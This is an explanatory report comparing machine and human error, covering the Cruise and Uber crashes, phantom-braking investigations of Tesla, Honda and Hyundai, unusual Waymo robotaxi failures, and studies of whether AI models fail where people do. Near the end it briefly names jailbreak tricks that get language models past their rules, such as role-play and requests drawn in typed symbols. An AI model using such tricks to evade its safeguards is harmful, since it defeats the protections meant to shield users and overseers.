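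The software correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the Cruise car's lane before the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing the lane. Koopman points out that this is inconsistent with California traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care. Human drivers do this every day, and in Reason's scheme a driver who knew the rule would be committing a violation.

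The next opportunity came 4.8 seconds before the car hit her. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that two other road users might collide. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact unrealistic. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or taken evasive action. A person who saw the Nissan heading toward the woman might well have slowed without knowing what would happen next.

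Two seconds before impact, the software's tracking of the woman became intermittent. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. Braking immediately would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly and did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. By then the software was responding to "occupied space" in front of the car. The delay of about half a second is shorter than most drivers' reaction time, so by human standards the first impact may not have been an error. It was still a poor result for software whose developers could have made it react sooner. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between these two standards depending on which step it is discussing.

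### A person under the car

Cruise (2023) explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that its collision detection software chose whether the car stayed put or cleared the road after an impact, based on who was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software wrongly registered a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent also found an error about the car's position. According to Koopman, this mapping error contributed to the decision to move, even though the car was already in the kerb lane.

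The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, but her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected the traction problem and brought the car to a stop 8.8 seconds after impact, but it still had no record of a person underneath. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

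Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would feel the bump and connect it with the woman who had been in front of the bonnet. Drivers have nevertheless dragged people without knowing it. The Expert Institute's *Commercial trucking accident leaves pedestrian in a coma* describes a delivery driver who unknowingly hit a pedestrian while turning into a warehouse and dragged them 20 yards. This is a brief case note from a firm that supplies expert witnesses, and it does not show how common such errors are. The lorry driver's error is also easier to explain, because he may have felt and seen very little, whereas the Cruise car's systems held several signs of what had happened and its software did not combine them.

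Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Cruise had not designed the car to wait for them. Koopman conjectures that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic influenced that choice. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of what the company had first disclosed.

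Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, according to the law firm's report (Cruise, 2024). If the estimate is right, the chance of meeting the problem at least once in that distance was between 5 and 40 per cent, so test driving was an unreliable way of finding it. Uber's cars had likewise driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal trip.

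The recall corrected only what the car did after a collision. US regulators had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general, which would include speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records five collisions with pedestrians among 1,113 reported conflicts, and in each the car had tried to avoid the person. The regulators closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating.

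### Operating errors and design decisions

Some of the software's errors in these crashes were operating errors, such as classing a woman as a vehicle or registering a frontal impact as a side impact. Others came from design decisions that people had made beforehand and the software followed exactly. Uber's engineers chose to discard the tracking history, to suppress braking for a second and to brake gently when a crash was unavoidable. Cruise's engineers let the car move off after a collision without waiting for a person to look. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported none. Koopman concludes that safety engineers must look beyond malfunctions to what he calls functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation.

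Although people wrote or trained all of the software, its design errors and its misclassifications call for different work. A reviewer could have found the rule about tracking history by reading the design and asking what would happen if the class kept changing. Only testing could have revealed that the software would classify this particular woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and some misclassifications will get through however much testing engineers do.

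The design decisions also largely explain why the operating errors became dangerous. Software that labels objects from sensor data will sometimes change a label, and a designer can plan for this without knowing when it will happen. This common error is nearly harmless if the software keeps the object's history when the label changes, but here the software discarded the history and the error became fatal. Similarly, a car that stays still after any collision with an unidentified object does not depend on correctly identifying the point of impact. The same reasoning led designers to put a wheel-shaped end on the landing-gear control.

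If a machine's error is an ordinary design error, familiar methods such as design reviews and hazard analysis apply, and the fix can be definite. Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history, ended action suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber did the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version included other changes.

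Research on human error also applies to the designers. Reason used the term "latent failures" for decisions by designers and managers that do no harm until circumstances expose them. In Tempe, Uber's designers guarded against false alarms and relied on the operator to respond to real hazards. People's difficulty in keeping watch over a reliable machine was already one of the best-known findings about human error, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. The designers could have predicted the failure of this safeguard from a catalogue of human error, with more confidence than they could have predicted from any catalogue how the software would interpret a woman with a bicycle.

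One form of error appears in both crashes. The software had tracked a pedestrian and then lost information about her, in Tempe when it changed her classification and in San Francisco when her track broke. A driver who sees a child run behind a parked van expects the child to come out on the other side. Two crashes cannot show how often software fails in this way, but engineers can check other vehicles for the same error. If the developer wrote rules for keeping and discarding tracks, engineers can read them. Otherwise, they can test whether the car still allows for a person who has disappeared from view.

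## Why do driver-assistance systems brake when nothing is there?

Uber's engineers made their software delay hard braking for a second because they feared false alarms. Owners of ordinary cars have reported thousands of such alarms, in which their cars slowed sharply on an open road with driver assistance on. Many of them call this phantom braking. It is a false positive, a response to a hazard that does not exist, while a missed hazard is a false negative.

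Two driver-assistance systems can brake when nothing is there. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Automatic emergency braking works even with cruise control off and applies the brakes when a crash seems imminent.

### Setting the threshold

Driving software has incomplete evidence about what is on the road, so it needs a threshold for how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes. A low threshold makes the car brake earlier and for more real hazards, but also for more shadows. Raising the threshold makes the ride smoother, but the software then misses more real hazards.

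A simple calculation shows where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, F the harm from braking for nothing, and M the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real obstacle is 99 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle reaches 1 per cent. At that threshold, the car would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the designers would still have chosen correctly. The formula assumes that braking prevents all of the harm M and that somebody can estimate the ratio of the two harms, and neither assumption is quite true. It also ignores drivers who get tired of false alarms and switch the system off.

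Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a large fleet. In a hypothetical example, a car brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles. At 60 mph, that is once in 167 hours of driving, or once in six million software cycles at ten cycles a second. An owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would experience about one false alarm a year and might soon forget it. But 695,000 such cars would together drive 8.34 billion miles a year and produce about 834,000 false alarms.

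Engineers can reduce both kinds of error at once by giving the software better evidence, such as data from a second type of sensor. They can also make the software wait until several cycles give the same result, but a car travelling at 70 mph covers nearly 16 metres in half a second. A third option is a gradual response. Honda's emergency braking first gives visual and audible warnings and brakes only if the driver does not respond, according to *Honda Collision Mitigation Braking System Problems Investigated*.

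The trade-off has become a regulatory dispute in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Manufacturers objected that the rule would cause more phantom braking, as Automotive News reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024). They have a financial interest in objecting, because better sensors are expensive until bought in large numbers, but the objection is sound for any given set of sensors.

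### What sets off the brakes

Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but in many cars it measures height poorly, so a bridge or a sign above the road can produce an echo much like that of a vehicle stopped in the lane. Designers have often made the software discount stationary echoes at high speed, which removes many false alarms but also makes the car more likely to miss a vehicle that really has stopped.

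In a camera image, the shadow of a bridge or a tree can form a dark patch with a sharp edge, which a network may classify as an object. A lorry approaching round a bend on an undivided road can briefly appear to be directly ahead, and an error of a metre in its estimated position makes the system place it in the car's lane.

A map error can make a car brake even when the car has detected everything correctly. For example, if a map gives a motorway the speed limit of the slip road beside it, the car may slow down abruptly. Correcting the map would help, but raising the detection threshold would not.

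Removing the radar therefore changes the mix of errors. A car with only cameras no longer receives misleading echoes from bridges, but it loses an independent measurement of distance. If a shadow looks like an obstacle, the car has no second sensor to check the camera against. If a car has both cameras and radar, its designers must decide which to rely on when their readings conflict.

### The Tesla investigation

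Tesla moved from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone in mid-2021. Complaints to NHTSA about its cars began to rise that November. On 16 February 2022 the regulator opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) counted 354 complaints over nine months. Owners said their cars braked at highway speeds without warning and at random, often repeatedly in a single drive.

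In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, an owner describes three sharp brakings within 10 to 20 minutes on a Californian highway, with nothing ahead. The driver then turned cruise control off. This repetition is a reason to doubt that the braking was random. A rare, purely random error would seldom occur several times in one trip, whereas conditions such as a low sun or a particular kind of road can last for an hour.

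NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter requesting data that complaints had reached 758 by 4 May 2022. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), the regulator asked for more data and divided the alleged defect into false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and excessive or unrequested braking. It also asked about 148 clips from an earlier inquiry that had turned out to show false slowdowns, requesting the speed before and after, the duration, and the average and peak deceleration for each.

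Those measurements matter because the typical complaint, a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, covers both gentle and very hard braking. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s², close to the most a car can manage on a dry road. One owner, quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*, reported slowing from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, which is at least about 5 m/s².

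NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, and Reuters reported the decision in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) on 2 July. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA (2026), in *Unexpected Brake Activation*, gave three main reasons:

- It had found no crashes, although it had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla held 25,731 reports.
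- The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not lose enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision.
- Reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two firmware updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022.

The regulator concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

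A rough calculation supports the point about distance. If the following driver brakes as hard as the car ahead but starts later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 20 mph and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is about 13 metres. A driver following one second behind at 70 mph has 31 metres and would be safe, though a tailgater might not be. If the car ahead braked from 70 mph to a standstill, the same delay would use up 47 metres, more than that driver has. The hazard was therefore low partly because alert drivers cut the braking short.

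### What complaint counts can show

Complaints are good evidence of what form an error takes. Hundreds of owners independently described the same problem, much as pilots did for Fitts and Jones, and many mentioned high speeds, sunshine and shadows on the road. Those details are enough for an engineer to decide where to start testing.

Complaints and owner reports are poor evidence of how often false braking happens. NHTSA received fewer than 5 per cent as many complaints as Tesla had reports, and Tesla's figure must also leave out drivers who told nobody. At a hypothetical rate of 834,000 false alarms a year, 25,731 reports over more than four years would cover under 1 per cent of the events. A much lower rate would produce the same count if owners reported a larger share of the events.

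NHTSA also noted that complaints rose and fell with public events, including Tesla's October 2021 recall of a faulty software update, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. This makes the complaints weaker evidence that the switch from radar to cameras caused the braking. The agency said that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the transition, but it did not say that removing the radar was the cause.

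The decline in complaints after 2022 should be interpreted with the same care. Both updates came out before the number of complaints reached 758 and before the three brakings on the Californian highway on 25 June. That does not prove that the updates failed, since owners may have installed them late or complained about older events. Drivers also adapted. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11479245*, one driver described learning after a couple of incidents to be ready with the accelerator. Drivers who have learned this, or who have read that the regulator already knows about the problem, have less reason to complain.

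Even so, the fall in complaints is probably real. NHTSA received 758 by May 2022 and only 424 more in the following four years, although the group of cars had grown. Fading publicity could explain part of that, but a drop to three reports in half a year is hard to explain if the cars still brake as they did. Tesla's many later software releases may have contributed more than the two that NHTSA named. The absence of crashes is firmer evidence than the decline, because people are more likely to report an error that led to a crash than one that frightened them.

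### Honda and other manufacturers

NHTSA began investigating Honda and Tesla in the same month. The Honda case concerned emergency braking in cars with both radar and a camera, so the removal of radar cannot explain all phantom braking. The investigation covered about 1.7 million CR-Vs and Accords and followed 278 complaints, six of them involving minor injuries, according to Jalopnik's *The Honda CR-V And Honda Accord Are Being Investigated For 'Phantom Braking'*.

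In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall, and widened the investigation to about three million vehicles. The agency itself had received 1,294 complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Across all sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Carrier Management reported 2,876 consumer complaints, a total that evidently includes the reports Honda held.

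Honda told the regulator that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both responses make the error harder to catalogue, because a dealer who cannot reproduce the braking does not learn what triggers it, and one who considers it normal has no reason to record it.

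Owners also sued Honda, and after eight years a jury found for the company, as the Miami Herald reported in *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Honda had argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective in law, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. The argument has force because any useful system will produce some false alarms, but it leaves open how many are too many.

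On 24 July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new software for 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs and attributed possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues", not to customers misunderstanding the system. Another Honda bulletin for the same cars described updates that change when driver assistance slows the car and by how much. Honda is treating the software as a product update and has not called it a recall. In *Product Update*, Erik Blank (2026), the manager responsible for Honda's recalls, told dealers to expect customer notices from late August.

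In May 2026, Hyundai recalled about 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles, whose camera software it described as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes (*Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall*, 2026). The software could brake for a real vehicle ahead earlier than a driver would expect, which makes this an unusually clear example of the threshold problem. Hyundai retuned the software to match drivers' expectations of timing and distance, according to TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026). Neither account gives the number of real hazards that the new setting will miss or detect later than the old one did.

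NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers another investigation, of the Honda Insight and Passport. In its investigation of the Volkswagen Atlas, NHTSA reviewed 187 reports. It is also investigating Daimler's heavy trucks, whose emergency braking may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle.

| Vehicles | Reports | Alleged crashes | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
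| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no action required |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | 2,876 | 47 | Software update for some models, July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 475 | 3 | Pending in December 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 376 | 4 | Recalled May 2026 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 187 | 1 | Pending in March 2026 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis opened 2025 |

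One in 14 Daimler reports involved a crash, and one of those crashes was fatal. None of the Tesla reports involved a crash. Manufacturers collect reports in different ways, so the ratios don't rank them fairly, but the difference matches what the distance calculation would predict. A truck that stops on a highway leaves the driver behind far less room than a car that loses 15 mph and speeds up again.

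### Would a person brake for nothing?

People also sometimes brake at a shadow or a plastic bag. A second look usually corrects the mistake, because they know that a bridge's shadow lies flat on the road. Drivers don't file complaints about their own needless braking, so there is no count to compare with the count for driver-assistance systems.

Pressing the wrong pedal is a well-documented human error. It is a slip, since the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. Phantom braking, like most errors of driving software, is closer to a mistake in Reason's sense. To address one version of the pedal error, cars with automatic gearboxes have had an interlock since the 1980s that requires the driver to press the brake before moving off.

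A petitioner asked NHTSA to treat the lack of similar protections in Teslas as a defect. He claimed that the interlock had proved its worth "beyond any doubt", as quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026). NHTSA found no basis for a defect investigation into the 2.26 million cars and closed the petition in March 2026 (*Defect Petition Interlock Request*, 2026).

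Drivers following another car are better prepared for a human driver's mistaken braking than for phantom braking. They can often see what the driver in front sees, such as a queue, a junction or a child near the kerb, and may lift off the accelerator before any brake lights come on. With phantom braking the road looks clear, so the brake lights are the first warning. The surprise lengthens their reaction time, and the distance lost grows in proportion. A false alarm that matched a common human one, such as slowing for a ball rolling towards the road, would be less dangerous even if it happened just as often.

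### A partial success

Manufacturers and regulators now know what phantom braking looks like and some of the conditions that trigger it. In Tesla's case they have probably reduced it a great deal. Its rate is still unknown outside the companies. Manufacturers could review a sample of braking events from the cars' records and publish the number of false ones per million miles. They would also need to publish the number of real hazards missed, because false alarms could fall simply because the threshold for braking had been raised.

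Knowledge of the problem has also spread poorly between manufacturers. Hyundai began building the cars it later recalled in April 2024, two years after NHTSA had opened its Tesla and Honda investigations. The regulator found no clear pattern by speed or conditions in similar complaints about the Fisker Ocean, an electric car, according to The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB Investigation Closes*. A designer who knows that a car may brake for nothing can test for it, but each manufacturer still has to find out which shadows, bridges or bends affect its own sensors and software.

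## What do the odd low-stakes failures of robotaxis show?

Phantom braking became familiar because thousands of owners reported it. Robotaxis have made stranger errors that happened only once or a few times and hurt nobody. These errors suggest that driving software lacks knowledge that every driver has, but they may instead come from ordinary engineering gaps and look strange because a machine made them. The difference matters for an error catalogue, because engineers can list gaps in a design but may not be able to list everything that people know without being taught.

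### Six cases and their causes

All six cases involve Waymo, which provides over half a million trips a week and runs far more robotaxis than its American competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it trailed at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind hit it at a low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the directions the tow truck and pickup faced. Software that expects a vehicle to travel roughly the way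 it faces would make this error, though Waymo did not describe the path its software had predicted.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, reported that poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road and not behind a kerb. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo completed, lists four conditions that had to hold together:

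- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

A dustbin beside the pole might therefore have prevented the collision. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

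Collisions with gates and chains happened more often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more between February and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, so the recall probably covers at least two different errors.

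Waymo's robotaxis began honking on 28 July 2024 in a San Francisco car park where the company kept them between rides. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) explains that Waymo had added software to prevent low-speed collisions. A car honked when another vehicle reversed towards it, which set off chain reactions in a lot full of manoeuvring robotaxis, according to heise's *Honking in parking lots at night*. Xataka On reported that Waymo had not expected its cars to honk so often while parking. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the honking continued after at least two software updates.

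In December 2024 a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, repeatedly circled a car park while taking a passenger, Mike Johns, to the airport. Fortune (2025) reported that a support agent told him over the car's speakers that there might be a "routing issue". Routing probably failed, but the agent's remark does not explain why the software kept choosing the same loop. Waymo put the delay at five minutes, according to Bacon's *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*.

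The last case is from April 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that water on a flooded road in the city washed an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek, and that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier that month. Waymo left the cause blank in its recall report. The Next Web attributes the error to software that had no rule requiring the car to stop for water. This is the outlet's own interpretation, though it fits Waymo's description of a car that "may slow but not stop". Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, where stopping is dangerous, so the software may have weighed the water against the risk of a collision from behind.

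### Comparing the errors with a driver's

For each error, a designer would want to know whether a licensed driver would make it in the same conditions, which indicates whether research on human drivers already covers it. The designer would also want to know whether every copy of the software would make the error, which indicates how widely it could spread, and whether a bystander would see it at once, which indicates whether anybody has a chance to intervene. The answers below are judgements based on the published accounts.

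| Case | Would a licensed driver do it? | Would every copy do it? | Would a bystander see it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Rarely | Probably; two did | Only just before contact |
| Utility pole | Rarely, mostly through inattention | Probably, with the same map and path | Only just before contact |
| Gates and chains | Sometimes, as with a thin chain at night | Probably for some of the barriers | Usually |
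| Honking | Not for hours | Yes, when parked together | Yes |
| Circling the car park | Not for so long | Unknown | After a loop or two |
| Floodwater | Yes | Probably, on fast roads | Yes, as the car reached the water |

The towed pickup is the best evidence that copies share errors. If one human driver in 50 would misjudge it, the chance that two independent drivers in a row would do so is one in 2,500. Two copies of the same software are not independent. Waymo's account does not include how many of its other cars passed the tow truck safely, so the case supports this reasoning but does not prove it.

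The honking fault appeared only when many robotaxis with the same rule parked together. A lone robotaxi among human drivers would have honked occasionally and with good reason, so a test of one car could have missed the fault.

A person who sees an error cannot always correct it. Johns soon knew something was wrong, but he told the agent he couldn't get out, and the agent could do little to stop the car. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger in Atlanta in May 2026 noticed her Waymo was not slowing as much as she expected before it hit a pool of water. A driver who noticed this could have braked.

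### Missing knowledge or ordinary gaps?

Some of these errors seem to come from missing knowledge. A child who has never driven knows that a wooden pole is hard whether or not there is a kerb in front of it, and that a towed truck goes where the tow truck pulls it. Someone who passes the same shops for the third time realises that they are not getting closer to the airport. Driving instructors do not teach these things, and catalogues of human error do not need to list them. Developers have to supply this knowledge through rules or training examples, without a complete list of what is needed. NHTSA raised a related concern in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), telling Waymo that several collisions involved clearly visible objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

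People drive into floods too, so often that the US National Weather Service has long campaigned with the slogan "Turn Around, Don't Drown". Like many of those drivers, Waymo's software detected the water, slowed down and carried on. Once explained, several of the other errors also look ordinary. The pole collision came from a missing line on a map and a poorly judged score. The pickup collision came from a prediction that usually holds for vehicles but failed for one being towed. A reviewer could find such errors by asking when each assumption in the software would be false. NHTSA did something like this when it asked Waymo how its system handled normally stationary objects that move, such as those on a trailer.

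The second explanation fits most of the cases better, but it relies on hindsight, and a gap that is easy to describe after a collision may have been very hard to find beforehand. When Waymo reported the pickup collisions, its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a driver, which would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 800 years. Few drivers will ever meet a pickup towed that way, but most would probably leave it plenty of room.

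The flood case, which looks the most human of the six, has also been hard to correct. The weather and map restrictions that Waymo imposed in April soon proved insufficient, and restrictions that rely on forecasts cannot protect a car from a storm that arrives before it is forecast. On 20 May 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded road (Claims Journal, 2026). The flooding began before the National Weather Service issued its warning, according to The Next Web, and Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the storm was unpredicted and rapid.

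Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September, after software updates that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded junction, and another sat disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through the water. If some of them had stopped on purpose, Waymo had replaced one error with its opposite, as can happen when engineers move the threshold for braking. The company suspended the service before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service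 ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Human drivers judge the depth of water from the height of the kerb, the wheels of the car in front and their memory of the road. They often misjudge it, but they seldom have to choose between driving into a torrent and stopping for every large puddle. Driving into floods is a familiar human error, but the knowledge a robotaxi needs to avoid it may be as hard to supply as the knowledge missing in its stranger failures.

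### How odd cases reach the public

News reports are a poor guide to what share of machine errors are strange, because reporters cover a robotaxi circling a car park but not a person who does the same for five minutes. Johns also filmed his ride and posted the video, whereas the cars that hit the pickup and the pole had no passengers to film the crashes.

Reports can also make errors seem worse than they were. The Los Angeles Times first reported that Johns had missed his flight, then corrected its story, now headed *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). OECD's *AI-Driven Taxi Malfunctions, Traps Passenger in Los Angeles* (2025), an entry in an incident database that draws on news reports, still lists the missed flight as a harm. The same database includes the honking, in OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024). An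 error catalogue compiled from news reports would contain far more amusing errors than dull ones.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 with 22 reports and eventually had 367. Of these, 109 involved crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Many such reports are mundane. In one, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a gate at a housing development began to close as a Waymo car approached, and the gate hit the car's side. In another, the car slowed and steered away from a closing gate, but the gate still touched a sensor at 1 mph. Human drivers have similar collisions but rarely report them.

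Recalls are a better sample than headlines, although a company often decides for itself whether an error warrants one. Waymo has also recalled software that let its cars move off too early after stopping for school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and software that could let them enter freeway construction zones at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Human drivers make both errors. Selection can therefore explain why machine errors seem so bizarre overall, but one well-documented collision with a towed pickup still shows that such an error is possible.

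### Are harmless errors a warning?

Aviation has a precedent for learning from errors that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same error on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. In 1976 the US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, so that pilots could report such events in confidence and other airlines could learn from them.

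Trivial and serious failures can have different causes, however. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining rates of minor injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Preventing falls and cut hands had done little to prevent an explosion. A harmless error is useful as a warning to the extent that it shares a cause with a serious accident, as it did at Dulles.

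By that standard, the flood is the most serious of the six cases. The car in the creek was empty, but a passenger could have drowned, and in Atlanta a journalist was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The towed pickup is also a strong warning, because the same wrong prediction at a much higher relative speed could kill someone. The pole is harder to assess. The car was moving at only 8 mph because it was pulling over, and poles seldom stand in the lanes of fast roads. Engineers would need to know which other solid objects received low damage scores, and whether the software in the cars that hit gates treated railway crossing barriers the same way.

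Neither the honking nor the circling car had an obvious way of causing an injury, but the circling exposed a weakness in a safeguard, because neither the passenger nor the support agent could promptly stop the car. Cruise's remote staff were also too late to stop the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The two cars went wrong for unrelated reasons, but in both cases the people who might have intervened had too little control.

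Sixteen harmless collisions with gates may be a strong warning, but they do not show how many harmful collisions to expect. A serious error may also occur without any minor ones before it.

Near-miss reporting also depends on hearing about events that caused no damage. Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. When the agency opened its Waymo investigation, it recorded that the non-crash incidents on its list came from "public sources". A car that drove through shallow floodwater undamaged would probably have reached that list only if somebody had seen it and made it public.

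## Do machines fail on the same cases as people?

The robotaxi cases are too few, and came to light too haphazardly, to show whether machines generally go wrong where people do. Researchers can test this with language models and image-recognition software by giving the same cases to both machines and people. Protections built around human error will catch many machine errors if machines and people fail on the same cases. If machines fail on different cases, designers need a new catalogue, which they can make only if those cases have something in common.

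### Are the errors random?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI errors differ from human errors more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. People usually make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and the mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know. Language models, according to the essay, err at seemingly random times and across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They are also just as confident when wrong as when right.

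Many safeguards depend on knowing when and where people make mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because long spells at one task cause errors, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery. If machine errors were spread evenly across a task, a checker would have to check the easy parts as carefully as the difficult ones.

The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and Schneier and Sanders concede that some AI errors are more like human errors than they look. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes the results of opinion polls. Some tricks that persuade models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, work on people too, while others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols, would not. One remedy they suggest is asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the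 answers, which a person would not tolerate. This helps with errors that vary with the wording, but not with an error the model makes every time.

Later measurements contradict the idea that the errors are simply random. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a small set of letters. It reports the rank correlation between how hard people found the items and how often a model missed them, which would be about 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if their orders were identical. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.41 and 0.42 for the commercial models GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku. The models therefore tended to miss what people found hard, but the tendency was moderate,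 since even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in rank.

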